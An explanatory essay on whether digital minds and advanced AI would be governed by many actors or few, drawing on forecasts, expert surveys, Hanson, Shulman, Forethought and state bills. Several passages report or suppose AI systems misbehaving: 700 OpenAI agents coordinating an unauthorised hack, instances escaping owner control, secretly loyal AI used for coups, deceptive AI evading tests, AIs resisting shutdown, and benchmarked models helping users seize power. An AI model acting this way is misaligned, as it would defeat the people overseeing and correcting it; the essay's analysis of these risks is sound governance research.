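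| Year | By use, median | By use, mean | By use, 97.5th percentile | By chips, moderate scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion | 532 million |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion |

The two methods' apparent agreement on one or two billion digital minds by 2050 depends heavily on the inputs chosen for the second. If each mind needs as much computing power as a human brain, which Shiller puts at 10¹⁵ operations per second, the second method's estimate falls from 2.3 billion to about 3 million. Across all of Shiller's chip scenarios, with between 0.001 and 10 percent of computing power going to digital minds, the estimates for 2050 range from about a thousand to 222 trillion. Shiller warns against treating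 the agreement as a confident prediction.

The methods also count different things. The first counts a virtual friend as one mind even when nobody is talking to it, and the second counts only minds that are running. Shiller expects a virtual friend to run for about six hours a week. If customers spread their conversations evenly across the week, chips that can run one friend at a time could therefore serve 28 friends.

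The first method's upper figures are probably too high, because Shiller added up the 97.5th percentile for every use, as if all of them became extremely popular at once. Its medians are probably too low, because a use with less than an even chance of appearing adds nothing to the total.

The mean forecast for 2050 is nine times the median, because a few possible futures contain enormous numbers of digital minds. In those futures, the most common kinds are AI employees, AI researchers and the inhabitants of simulations, whereas social companions and assistants are the most common in the median forecast. This difference could affect the number of people who decide how digital minds are treated, because a billion virtual friends might have nearly a billion users, while a billion AI researchers could all work for a handful of companies.

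Shiller doesn't forecast each company's share. But he has argued elsewhere that today's AI giants may not dominate the future chatbot market, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*. If they don't, an agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might not cover the companies that sell most of the virtual friends.

The computing power that a mind needs also affects who could run one. The 7 billion parameters of Llama-2 7B take up about 3.5 gigabytes at four bits each, so they fit on a home graphics card. If a digital mind could be that small and somebody published its parameters, hobbyists could run it. Shiller expects most digital minds to run in data centres instead, partly because data centres can keep their chips in use. The owners of the hardware would then remain a much smaller group than the users.

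### How much the choice of experts matters

Most of Caviola and Saad's participants had some connection to communities that take digital minds seriously, such as the online forum LessWrong or effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Caviola and Saad can't tell whether these participants have learned something that other people haven't or have reinforced one another's beliefs.

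The results could depend heavily on who was recruited. The digital minds researchers gave a median chance of 50.5 percent that digital minds would exist by 2040, while the professional forecasters gave 15 percent, though with only seven forecasters, that figure is not very reliable either. Results from a separate survey of 582 AI researchers were closer to those of the full group, with a median 70 percent chance of AI with subjective experience by 2100, compared with 65 percent for digital minds in Caviola and Saad's survey.

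This bias probably matters less for the location forecasts than for the timing and growth forecasts. Someone who doubts that digital minds will ever exist could still agree that the leading AI countries would make most of them. A bigger concern is that 42 of the 50 participants who named their country lived in the United States or Britain, and they may have known American companies better than Chinese ones. But even if they had mistakenly swapped the two countries' shares, the effective number would be the same.

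### What experts want governments to do

Between February and April 2026, researchers interviewed 29 experts about the governance of digital minds. Almost all opposed legislation on digital minds for now. A few had mixed views, and several of these favoured narrow laws. One supported legislation of some kind. The experts generally preferred to build institutions quietly, because a loud public campaign might backfire.

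State bills in Ohio and Oklahoma would rule out legal personhood for AI. The Ohio bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" and stop them from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. The Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, wants to stop companies from blaming their AI for accidents, and thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) lists Idaho, Utah, Washington, South Carolina and Missouri as states that have passed or considered similar legislation.

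All 27 experts who discussed such bills had concerns about them, although they generally agreed that current AI systems shouldn't have rights. Some thought a ban on personhood could be premature and prevent trade that would benefit both people and AI systems. Others objected to legislatures deciding a scientific question about consciousness. Many doubted that the bills would have much effect.

The bills also show that counting countries can miss some of the actors. The United States is one place in the survey, but up to 50 states could each give the same digital mind a different legal status. A federal law could replace the state laws with a single rule, which would reduce the number of actors but make a mistake harder to escape. The experts were unsure whether early laws would be hard to reverse or would make little difference in the long run.

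The experts agreed most about international coordination among themselves, which all 25 who discussed it thought was a robustly good idea. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the interviewers were already planning a coordination project and chose people whose work suggested they would have useful views. Still, experts can share findings and agree on methods without waiting for a government or company to accept a rule.

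The field has few contacts in China, however. The interviewers knew of very few researchers there who work on digital minds, though several experts thought China might in some ways be more open to the subject than Western countries. Caviola and Saad's participants expected about 30 percent of digital minds to come from China, so a network of people already in the field would barely include one of the two countries whose cooperation matters most.

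## Whether a large population of digital minds means many actors or few

Suppose one company runs a million instances of one model, all in one country, and every instance is a digital mind. The number of actors is a million if we count instances, but one if we count models, owners or states.

How many actors to count depends on the rule. A rule against mistreatment has to protect a million instances, because each could suffer separately, though being affected doesn't necessarily make them actors. Instances also count separately for security if any one of them could do serious damage alone. For a safety test, it makes more sense to count the model. All the instances have the same trained parameters, so a fault that shows up in a few probably exists in the rest, and the company can retrain them all together. Anyone who wants the company to stop making copies has to persuade the owner, and only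 the state can sign a treaty.

Adding minds may therefore add very few actors. If a rival company in the same country runs 250,000 instances of its own model, the total rises to 1.25 million. The two companies then run 80 and 20 percent of the instances, so the effective number of owners is only about 1.5, and there is still one state.

Many instances of today's models probably aren't actors. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026) points out that they don't share memories, and that many exist only long enough to do one small task without knowing how it fits into a larger project. Such an instance has little opportunity to bargain with anyone, while a digital mind that kept its memories for years would have much more.

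### Four scenarios

| Scenario | Who decides what happens to a million copies | Whose agreement a rule on their treatment needs |
|---|---|---|
| A few firms own the minds | One company | The few firms, or their governments |
| Users hold the minds | Up to a million users | Nearly every user |
| The minds have legal rights | The minds themselves, within the law | Governments, and perhaps the minds |
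| Emulated people live in a few dense cities | One clan of copies | City governments and the clans that support them |

If three firms own all the digital minds, those three can agree on how to treat them, and making another billion copies doesn't add anyone to the negotiations. This is true only while the firms control the minds. The Irish Times' *Report finds 700 ‘rogue’ OpenAI agents worked together on hack* (2026) describes how many instances of OpenAI's models coordinated a hack without permission in July 2026. Instances that permanently escaped their owner's control would be at least one more actor.

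The million minds could instead belong to a million users who each run one downloaded copy of the model at home. A ban on cruelty would then depend on a million households obeying it, and the police can't easily see what happens on a home computer. If one user in 10,000 ignored the ban, 100 minds would suffer.

Copying can also concentrate ownership quickly. If one user rents enough servers to run another million copies, that user holds half of all the minds. The effective number of holders falls from a million to four, although nobody else has given up a copy.

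Digital minds with legal rights could own property, sign contracts and refuse work. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, warned against this kind of independence in a BBC interview. According to ABC Color's *Directivo de Microsoft alerta contra entrenar la IA* (2026), he said that AI able to set its own goals, earn money and own assets would essentially be a new silicon species that could compete with people for resources.

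A million digital minds with rights might not be a million separate actors. If they were copies that would all give the same answer to the same offer, a negotiator who persuaded or offended one would persuade or offend them all. The company that trained them could also have decided their answer in advance. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask whether it would be objectionable to design new minds' preferences so that they consent to an arrangement. If a company did this, the minds' consent would show little more than what the company wanted.

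### Clans and cities in Hanson's world

*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) imagines a world run by emulated people, or "ems". It assumes that ems are cheap to make and copy and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, then uses standard economics and other sciences to work out what would follow. Employers would train one em and copy it as often as they needed, so the most productive people would have the most copies. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects the whole population to be copied from a few hundred to a thousand scanned humans, with possibly billions or trillions of copies of each.

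Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a clan. In his scenario, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each known by a single name, such as John. Ems trust their clans more than people today trust their families, so clans handle much of what individuals or companies handle now, including finance, legal liability, wage negotiations, shopping and politics.

If the million instances were all copies of John, a firm that wanted to hire them would negotiate with John's clan. Someone cheated by one John could seek compensation from the clan, so the clan would have a reason to keep its members honest. A trade union also bargains for many workers at once, but its members often disagree in public, whereas Hanson expects clans to stay united by avoiding situations in which members argue or compete.

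Cities reduce the number of governments. Traffic limits the size of today's cities, but ems can meet in virtual reality without moving their brains, so their cities can grow much larger. Ems also have a strong reason to live close together, because communication delays feel longer to faster minds. Hanson's typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed. Light takes at least 0.0001 seconds to travel 15 kilometres and back, which feels like a tenth of a second to such an em. If two ems were 6,000 kilometres apart, each would wait 40 subjective seconds for a reply.

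Hanson therefore puts most ems in a few big city-states. In a passage that Econlib quotes from the book, he adds that nations and cities would merge, leaving only a few huge nations that mattered. In that case, a treaty would need only a few signatories.

Governments that signed a treaty might have trouble keeping it. Hanson thinks shifting coalitions of clans may dominate city politics and make lobbying and policy changes costly. A thousand clans could form 499,500 different two-clan coalitions, and a treaty that suits one coalition may not suit the next. Enforcement could also be difficult, because an inspector and the manager being inspected might be copies of the same person. Hanson expects favouritism within clans to be a bigger problem than favouritism within families is today.

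A city could also end up with one dominant actor. Hanson thinks strong central rulers are more feasible among ems, partly because a ruler can run faster than everyone else and fill trusted posts with short-lived copies of himself. A few big cities could still go to war with each other, and Hanson expects them to fight fewer small wars but more big ones.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, doubts that clans would form. He expects ems to be more like obedient robots, which would work in their human owners' teams and own nothing. He also thinks large em cities might lead to free-trade zones but not to national mergers, especially if the em era lasted only the couple of years that Hanson suggests. If Caplan is right about the ems' motives, firms and other human owners would make all the decisions in Hanson's world.

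Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrived. That now looks wrong, because AI has advanced much faster than he expected and nobody has emulated a human brain. But his analysis of clans depends only partly on the minds being emulated brains, so it could apply to any minds that people can copy cheaply, provided that the copies trust each other and can own things.

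### How copies might act as one

Copies with the same values don't always want the same outcome. Two copies that each want to be rich may fight over the same money, whereas two that want their company to prosper share an aim, and neither minds which of them gets the credit.

Even selfish copies might cooperate because they think alike. Oesterheld describes Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, under which someone playing a prisoner's dilemma against a sufficiently similar opponent should cooperate, because this makes the opponent more likely to cooperate too.

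Take the payoffs from Barrett's two-country example: 2 each for cooperating, nothing for defecting together, and 3 for a lone defector while the other loses 1. Let q be the chance that the second copy makes the same choice as the first. The first copy can then expect

- 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 if it cooperates
- 3(1 − q) if it defects

Cooperating is better if q is above two thirds. Some decision theorists disagree, arguing that defecting is still better because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. For governance, how the copies have learned to reason matters more than which side is right.

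Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of emulations whose members willingly die for the group. An employer could save an emulation when it was rested and focused, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might increase productivity severalfold. Members of such a group, or "superorganism", would accept deletion, whereas an emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape.

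If competition pushed wages down to the cost of running an emulation, even a modest advantage would let these groups outbid everyone else for hardware. Deleting copies would also keep a group's values stable, because the group could test one saved version thoroughly and run each copy too briefly for its values to change.

People might be less reluctant to accept this than it seems. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. An emulation that thought this way might see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as some soldiers accept death.

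A group like this could fill an army, a civil service and a police force with copies of one trusted mind. Billions of workers would then amount to one actor. Shulman also describes how two such groups could enforce a treaty, even if they distrusted each other:

1. Each sends copies to joint inspection teams, which work inside a program that both sides can check.
2. Any inspector can warn the outside world about a violation, but other messages have to be short and public.
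3. The inspectors regularly return to an earlier saved state, so they can't carry secrets home.

This would address one of the main obstacles to an agreement on AI between the United States and China, since each fears what the other's inspectors might learn. Shulman thinks similar arrangements could eventually join many groups into a singleton. A singleton could prevent ruinous competition but could also make a totalitarian government permanent.

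Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that even agents with perfectly matched values can coordinate poorly. Values tend to be more unified within a firm than within a nation, and keeping them unified gets harder as a group grows. Short-lived copies may also innovate less, and it may be impossible to combine copies that have adapted to different jobs into one mind with all their skills. Hanson thinks property rights and contracts could bring most of the same benefits more cheaply. He concludes that brain emulations might, at most, form somewhat larger organisations than people do.

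Hanson's reply seems stronger against a single world-spanning group than against large groups in general. Both writers expect copies to work together unusually well, but an agreement among 1,000 clans would be very different from one between two superorganisms.

Companies already do part of what Shulman describes. They start each instance from the same saved parameters and often end it after a task, which leaves little time for its values to change. Whatever the instance learned is also lost unless someone saves it, which is the drawback Hanson had in mind.

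### Whether different AIs could merge

AIs from different developers don't start out with the same values, but they might be able to combine them. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them with two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other does. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but it is harder to make managers act in the owners' interests. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to pursue their combined goals.

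Suppose each AI has a utility function, which scores every outcome. An AI with 60 percent of the resources scores a plan at 10, and an AI with the other 40 percent scores it at −5. A merged AI that weighted the scores by resources would give the plan 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5, or 4, and go ahead. The AI with fewer resources might still agree to merge because it would get its way on other plans.

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai used this possibility to question Hanson's hope that people could retire comfortably if AIs kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect people's property. Dai argued that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace. Dai also worried that an AI that lets people shut it down might be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put safer AIs at a disadvantage.

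A merger could also make the usual counts of actors misleading. If the million instances merged with the rival's 250,000, the two companies would still be legally separate, but a government that negotiated with both might be dealing with one AI.

It's far from certain that AIs could merge in this way. Today's AIs have no list of scores to add up, and any preferences they have may be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can read. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* suggests that merging may therefore be no more realistic for AIs than for people, and that cooperating even with a near-copy may not be trivial. Two AIs could perhaps train a successor together and give it their resources, but each would have to check that the successor didn't secretly favour the other. An AI that could copy itself anywhere might also find it easier than a person would to break a promise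 and hide.

Others accept that AIs will get better at coordinating but expect this to happen gradually. People would then see AIs forming larger alliances and could intervene before one alliance controlled everything. People might also hand important decisions to AIs while these were only modestly better than humans at coordinating. At that stage, AIs with different goals would still have reason to prefer laws and trade to fighting.

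Gradual growth could still end in a single agent, and the warning it gives helps only if people have time to act on it. If the number of separate AI alliances halved every year, it would fall from 1,000 to one in about ten years. If it halved every month, the fall would take about ten months, less than the 18 months that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would need to start.

### Drift, conflict and shared mistakes

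Copies can also become less alike. A new em starts with exactly the same memories and habits as the original but then has its own experiences. Hanson isn't sure whether its identity changes gradually or in jumps. In the prisoner's dilemma above, copies that match each other's choices 95 percent of the time have good reason to cooperate. If years of different work reduced this to 60 percent, similarity alone would no longer give them enough reason to cooperate, and they might have become several actors instead of one.

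Instances can conflict even before they diverge. If half of the million instances negotiate rents for tenants and the other half for landlords, they'll oppose each other because their clients do. In the laboratory AI race, changing the description of a company's executive affected language models' conduct far more than changing the number of rivals. Instances of one model with different instructions may therefore behave like different actors.

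Where copies do remain alike, they may all make the same mistake. Suppose each of the million instances has a one-in-a-million chance of making a dangerous error on any given day. The average is one error a day, whether or not the instances err independently. If they do, there will be three errors or fewer on about 98 percent of days. If they always err together, almost every day will pass without an error, but on one day in a million there will be a million errors. A hospital or power company might cope with three errors, but not with a million.

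Similarity also makes copies less useful for checking each other's work. Suppose the company asks n instances to estimate how risky a plan is and averages their answers. If r is the correlation between any two instances' errors, the average is as reliable as the average from

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.01, a million instances are worth about 100 independent judges. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about ten. A thousand weakly correlated instances would be nearly as good as a million, so the company would gain more by consulting a different model than by running more copies of the same one.

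Similarity among copies also has some advantages. The unilateralist's curse would be weak among copies that always made the same judgments, and a company that finds a shared fault can correct every copy with one update, provided it still controls them all.

### Votes for copies

If digital minds had political rights, governments would have to decide how to count them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that software can reproduce as fast as hardware allows, which could compress centuries of human population growth into a fraction of a lifetime. In a country with 200 million human voters and a million digital minds, the minds would outnumber the human voters within eight months if their population doubled every month. If each mind had a vote, they could then control taxes, welfare payments and property law under ordinary democratic principles.

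Welfare would also become harder to fund. Suppose an annual budget of $20 billion gives a million people $20,000 each. If nine million digital copies also claimed equal shares, everyone would get $2,000. That might be plenty for a digital mind but too little for a person to live on.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that people would change the rules if humans could copy themselves like this. For example, anyone who made copies might have to share one vote with them, so a mind that made 999,999 copies would have a millionth of a vote, as would each copy. Governments could also limit reproduction with permits, or require parents to show they could pay for their offspring.

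If a mind and its copies had to share one vote, the mind couldn't win an election by copying itself. But after a few decades, a million copies might have different jobs, friends and opinions, and giving each a millionth of a vote would then seem unfair. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one.

Hanson also thinks one vote per em would work badly, and suggests that votes could depend on speed. Running an em twice as fast costs roughly twice as much. If votes were proportional to speed, one em at 1,000 times human speed would have as many votes as 1,000 copies at human speed, and would cost about as much to run. Copying would therefore bring no advantage, but rich ems could still buy votes by buying more hardware. Hanson adds that the system would require intrusive monitoring.

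Shulman and Bostrom also consider a bargain in which digital minds get 99.99 percent of resources and people get 0.01 percent. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, people's share would be 100 times the size of today's entire economy. The bargain would be hard to keep once digital minds vastly outnumbered people. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority want to keep it. People would then depend on those minds continuing to want that.

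### One company's rule for every instance

A company can protect its models from some mistreatment without an election or a treaty. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. The ban took effect on November 12. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that it covers only extreme cases and exempts common forms of frustration, dark creative themes, and testing and research. According to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*, Anthropic enforces the ban mainly by letting Claude end the conversation.

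Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to people who use its apps, developers who build on its models, customers of cloud providers and resellers, and the end users of other companies' products that include Claude. A single decision by Anthropic therefore covers every instance that outsiders can use, however many there are.

The same company can also withdraw the rule at any time. The rule applies to users, so it doesn't govern how Anthropic trains its models, and the company hasn't published a full definition of abuse. The rule might protect nobody, since Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status.

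Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, objects to the thinking behind such protections. He argues that AIs aren't conscious and that consciousness may arise only in living things. He says Anthropic is training Claude to believe that it may be conscious and may deserve rights, and that people then mistake Claude's uncertainty about its own status for evidence. He thinks an AI that believed it had rights might be impossible to control.

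Suleyman is right that a model's statements about itself are weak evidence of experience if its training encouraged them. But that doesn't show it has none, and whether consciousness requires a living body is still an open question. His warning about control applies more to the training than to the ban, because a company can forbid cruelty to a machine without teaching the machine that it has rights.

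Training affects far more instances than any single conversation does. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document the company uses to train Claude, mostly aims to give it good judgement rather than a rule for every situation, so instances may act differently depending on their circumstances. But if training on the document gave Claude a mistaken view of its own rights, all million instances could have the same grievance.

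Anthropic's rule also doesn't bind other developers. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft wouldn't adopt comparable welfare measures and that Suleyman would oppose them as long as he kept his job. If Anthropic and Microsoft each ran half a million digital minds, protecting all of them would take two decisions, one by each company.

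## Arguments for keeping several independent actors

Easy agreement helps only if the few who agree choose something that everyone else can live with.

Concentration of power doesn't prove that those who hold it would choose badly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment also has to explain how the powerful would do harm and why the available safeguards would fail. It adds that spreading AI widely isn't automatically safe either.

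### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three ways a small group could get around them:

- Leaders replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them.
- Someone who controls a developer gives its systems a secret loyalty, and those systems build the same loyalty into their successors.
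- A few people keep the strongest abilities in hacking, weapons design and strategy to themselves.

In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, the head of the only American AI project sells the military AI that is secretly loyal to him. Nobody outside the project knows enough to find the hidden loyalty, and combat robots eventually surround the White House. A second developer of similar ability might have found the loyalty, or supplied AI to monitor the first developer's systems.

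Adding developers also adds people who could attempt a coup. If each developer's leader had an independent 1 percent chance of trying, the chance that at least one of five would try is about 5 percent. Having several developers is therefore safer only if the others can stop an attempt. They might not be able to, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. A head of state might also have authority over all the developers.

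Nobody has staged such a coup, and the argument is about AI that is better than top human experts at the skills needed to seize power. In April 2025, Forethought expected the number of leading projects to shrink because of rising costs, AI that speeds up AI research, and government centralisation. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the only developers that had ever led a hard science benchmark. The same three were ahead in late 2026, so the number of developers at the very top hadn't fallen.

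The number of independent actors might still fall. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) models competing family lines that accumulate power, which helps them win later conflicts over resources. In the model's large societies, power always ended up with a few when nothing checked the competition. AI companies differ from family lines, but a leading developer can similarly use its lead to buy more chips or lobby for rules that hold back its rivals.

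### Whether AI would refuse to help

If AI systems also refused improper orders, they could replace part of the check that soldiers and officials provide. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested whether 24 models from American and Chinese developers would help users gain power at someone else's expense. The models refused 23.6 percent of requests on average. Refusals rose from 13.8 percent when one person would lose power to 41.3 percent when a whole society would, so the models helped with most requests even in those cases.

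The requests didn't mention any illegal or violent methods, and the models answered with their reasoning turned off. A model might refuse more often if someone asked it to plan a coup, but an executive might have access to a version with few safeguards.

The models' average refusal rates across all the requests, including some that had nothing to do with power, ranged from 1.3 to 35.2 percent. If one company's model refuses a request, the user can try another's, so having more developers could weaken this check unless they all follow the same rule.

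### Settlements that might never expire

Bad governments have usually ended when their leaders died, lost a war or faced a revolt. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power could use AGI to make a constitution last indefinitely:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it.
2. It gives the AGI authority over military and police AI.
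3. It stores copies in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check that later versions haven't drifted from their goals.

Leaders could also stay in power as digital copies of themselves, or design later generations to approve of their rule. Such a dictatorship would need little surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel.

Forethought argues that today's decisions could have permanent effects. The usual objection is that these effects will fade, as they nearly always have. Forethought compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. History might settle too if technology put an end to deaths, revolts and surprises. This explains how an arrangement could become permanent, but it assumes that people can give an AI a goal and keep it unchanged, which nobody has done with an AI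 powerful enough to make this possible.

Having several actors doesn't remove the danger. Two countries could program their armies to forever enforce a treaty that might be as unfair to everyone else as a dictator's constitution. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) therefore favours temporary rules for any multinational AGI project. A draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would require permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But members who did well under the temporary rules would have a reason to keep them.

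### One developer with nobody to check it

If a single project supplied all the AI that an army used, one hidden flaw could affect every weapon. If each developer had an independent 5 percent chance of supplying compromised systems, an army with one supplier would have a 5 percent chance of being entirely compromised. With three equal suppliers, the chance that at least part of the army was compromised would rise to 14 percent, but the chance that all of it was compromised would fall to about 0.01 percent.

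Having three suppliers for an army is better than having one if the uncompromised two thirds of the army can stop the compromised third, but worse if a third is enough to seize power. The suppliers also have to be independent. If three arms companies all use one developer's AI to design their weapons, that developer could subvert all three.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a single organisation would put fewer resources into attacking its own systems to find weaknesses than a whole industry would, so a deceptive AI would be more likely to escape notice. But each additional developer could also produce a deceptive AI, so adding developers would reduce accidents only if their tests prevented more accidents than their systems caused.

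In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought expects that a single project would have fewer systems to protect from theft and more money to protect them, but would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought thinks centralisation would probably do more to stop small groups from stealing a model than to stop China, which has the resources for a difficult attack and would have a stronger motive.

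### Rivals who strike first

A government might fight rather than lose power permanently. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that rivals with weapons of mass destruction might attack if they merely believed that one project could take over the world. Forethought thinks this belief could be reasonable, because the first AGI project might become a de facto world government if its AI improved quickly enough. Other countries might bomb the project, steal its model or neglect safety to catch up.

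Forethought's proposal for an international project could make losing the AI race less frightening. Countries that stopped training frontier models would receive cheap access to AI, a share of the project's equity and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. But nobody could punish a project powerful enough to break that promise. A country with its own advanced AI would have less need to trust the project.

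Having several countries develop AI matters more for reassuring rival states than having several companies do so. Splitting one American project into five might not reassure the Chinese government, which could expect the US government to take control of whichever company won. Having several developers doesn't guarantee peace, since some tabletop exercises simulating AI races ended in cyberattacks or war even with two states and two companies competing.

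### How many people should hold power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* examines how many people should share control of the future if their values differ as much as those of randomly chosen people. It measures success by the moral view its author would hold after careful reflection.

The model has three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to use distant space to create as many flourishing beings as possible. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible. "Easygoers" care mainly about what happens nearby, so the other two can buy distant resources cheaply. If every bodhisattva and rival is equally wealthy, the bodhisattvas' share of distant space equals the fraction of the two groups' members who are bodhisattvas.

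Let p be the chance that a powerholder is a bodhisattva, q the chance of a rival and N the number of powerholders. The bodhisattvas' expected share is then

[p / (p + q)] × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ]

The first bracket is their average share when at least one person competes for distant space, and the second is the chance that somebody does.

Forethought then adds "destroyers", any one of whom reduces the value to zero, for example by triggering a disaster that destroys the universe. If d is the chance that a powerholder is a destroyer, the second bracket becomes (1 − d)ᴺ − (1 − d − p − q)ᴺ. The table assumes one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people.

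| Powerholders | Expected share of value, no destroyers | With one destroyer per million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 million | 50% | 18% |
| 10 million | 50% | 0.002% |

Diversity can also help people trade. Suppose everyone values a dollar spent on a shared cause at a thousandth of a dollar spent on their own favourite project. Nobody would fund the shared cause alone. But if 2,000 people agree to pay a dollar each, everyone gets the equivalent of two dollars spent on their own project. The deal benefits everyone once more than 1,000 people take part.

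A third benefit is better reflection. A lone ruler might hear only from flatterers, while several powerholders with different views could challenge one another. Forethought expects most of this gain to come from going from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred, though expanding the group to about 10,000 could add more value by including people with rare moral insights.

Together, Forethought's models put the best number of powerholders at roughly 10,000 to a million. This range depends heavily on guesses, such as how common bodhisattvas are, which Forethought estimates at anywhere from one person in four to one in a million. Forethought also thinks it unlikely that one person could destroy so much. It thinks the best number is probably higher than the models suggest, partly because extreme concentration of power is unfair and tends to favour the wrong people.

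None of this is a strong argument for more developers. If only their chief executives held power, going from three developers to ten would raise the expected share in the table's example from 0.03 to 0.1 percent. A single project that answered to a million voters could raise it far more, if the voters really controlled the project.

### One decision-maker for the world

More diversity also means more conflict, which is the starting point of the case for a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses the term for a single top decision-maker, which could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that enforces a few basic rules, or even a moral code that everyone has reason to enforce.

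A singleton could stop arms races, including AI races, which tend to become more dangerous as competitors are added. It could also prevent a wasteful rush to colonise space, or competition that favours ruthless beings over happy ones. Independent states may be unable to solve such problems, because each has to worry about what the others will do.

Bostrom's main objection to a singleton is that "all the eggs are in one basket". A badly run country can lose citizens to its neighbours, copy their successful policies or fall behind until its people demand change, but a singleton has no neighbours to compete with or learn from. It could preserve different societies inside its borders as a safeguard, though it would have to keep choosing to do so. Bostrom thinks Earth will probably end up with a singleton anyway, in which case the important question is how to get a good one.

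A singleton doesn't require a single AI developer, since a world government could license fifty of them. A country with only one developer could still face powerful rivals abroad.

### One Western project, or several

Supporters of a single Western AGI project hope to end the race between American companies and pool their computing power. That might give the United States a larger lead over China, and so more time to slow down when AI became dangerous.

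Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western AI project, led by the US, would do more harm than good. China might respond by centralising its own developers, or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan. Pausing a project founded to beat China might also be politically hard. The project would have no Western competitor to expose misconduct or offer the public better access to AI. It would also be closer to the US government, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

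A government could reduce some of these disadvantages by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But the project, as a monopoly, could still withdraw access whenever its leaders changed the policy, whereas a company in a competitive market has to offer good products to survive.

Part of the argument looks weaker after 2026. Forethought believed that governments could feasibly regulate the worst effects of racing between Western companies. But by early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three major AI bills, and the White House accord did not limit the speed of AI development. If regulation keeps failing, the realistic alternative to a single project is a race with few rules.

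### Shared control of one project

An international project might reduce racing without putting one country in charge. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* bases its proposal on Intelsat, an organisation that several countries set up to own a global satellite communications system. According to the paper, Intelsat shows that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance. However, satellites couldn't help one member overpower the rest. Forethought also doesn't claim that a joint AGI project is the right approach.

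The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so it could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need at least five other founders to agree, and any four founders could block a major decision.

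Half of the data centres would be outside the United States. The nine founders would each hold part of the encrypted model, and six would have to agree to decrypt it. All nine would also have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If any founder could use the switches alone, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of doing so by mistake, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would be 37 percent, but the project could recover from that more easily than from a coup.

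These safeguards might slow the project enough for an outsider to overtake it. They might also fail if the project succeeds, because the US government could seize the American data centres and use the AI there to bypass its partners. Forethought tentatively prefers this arrangement to the alternatives, but worries that well-regulated private companies would concentrate power less.

### Few developers, many overseers

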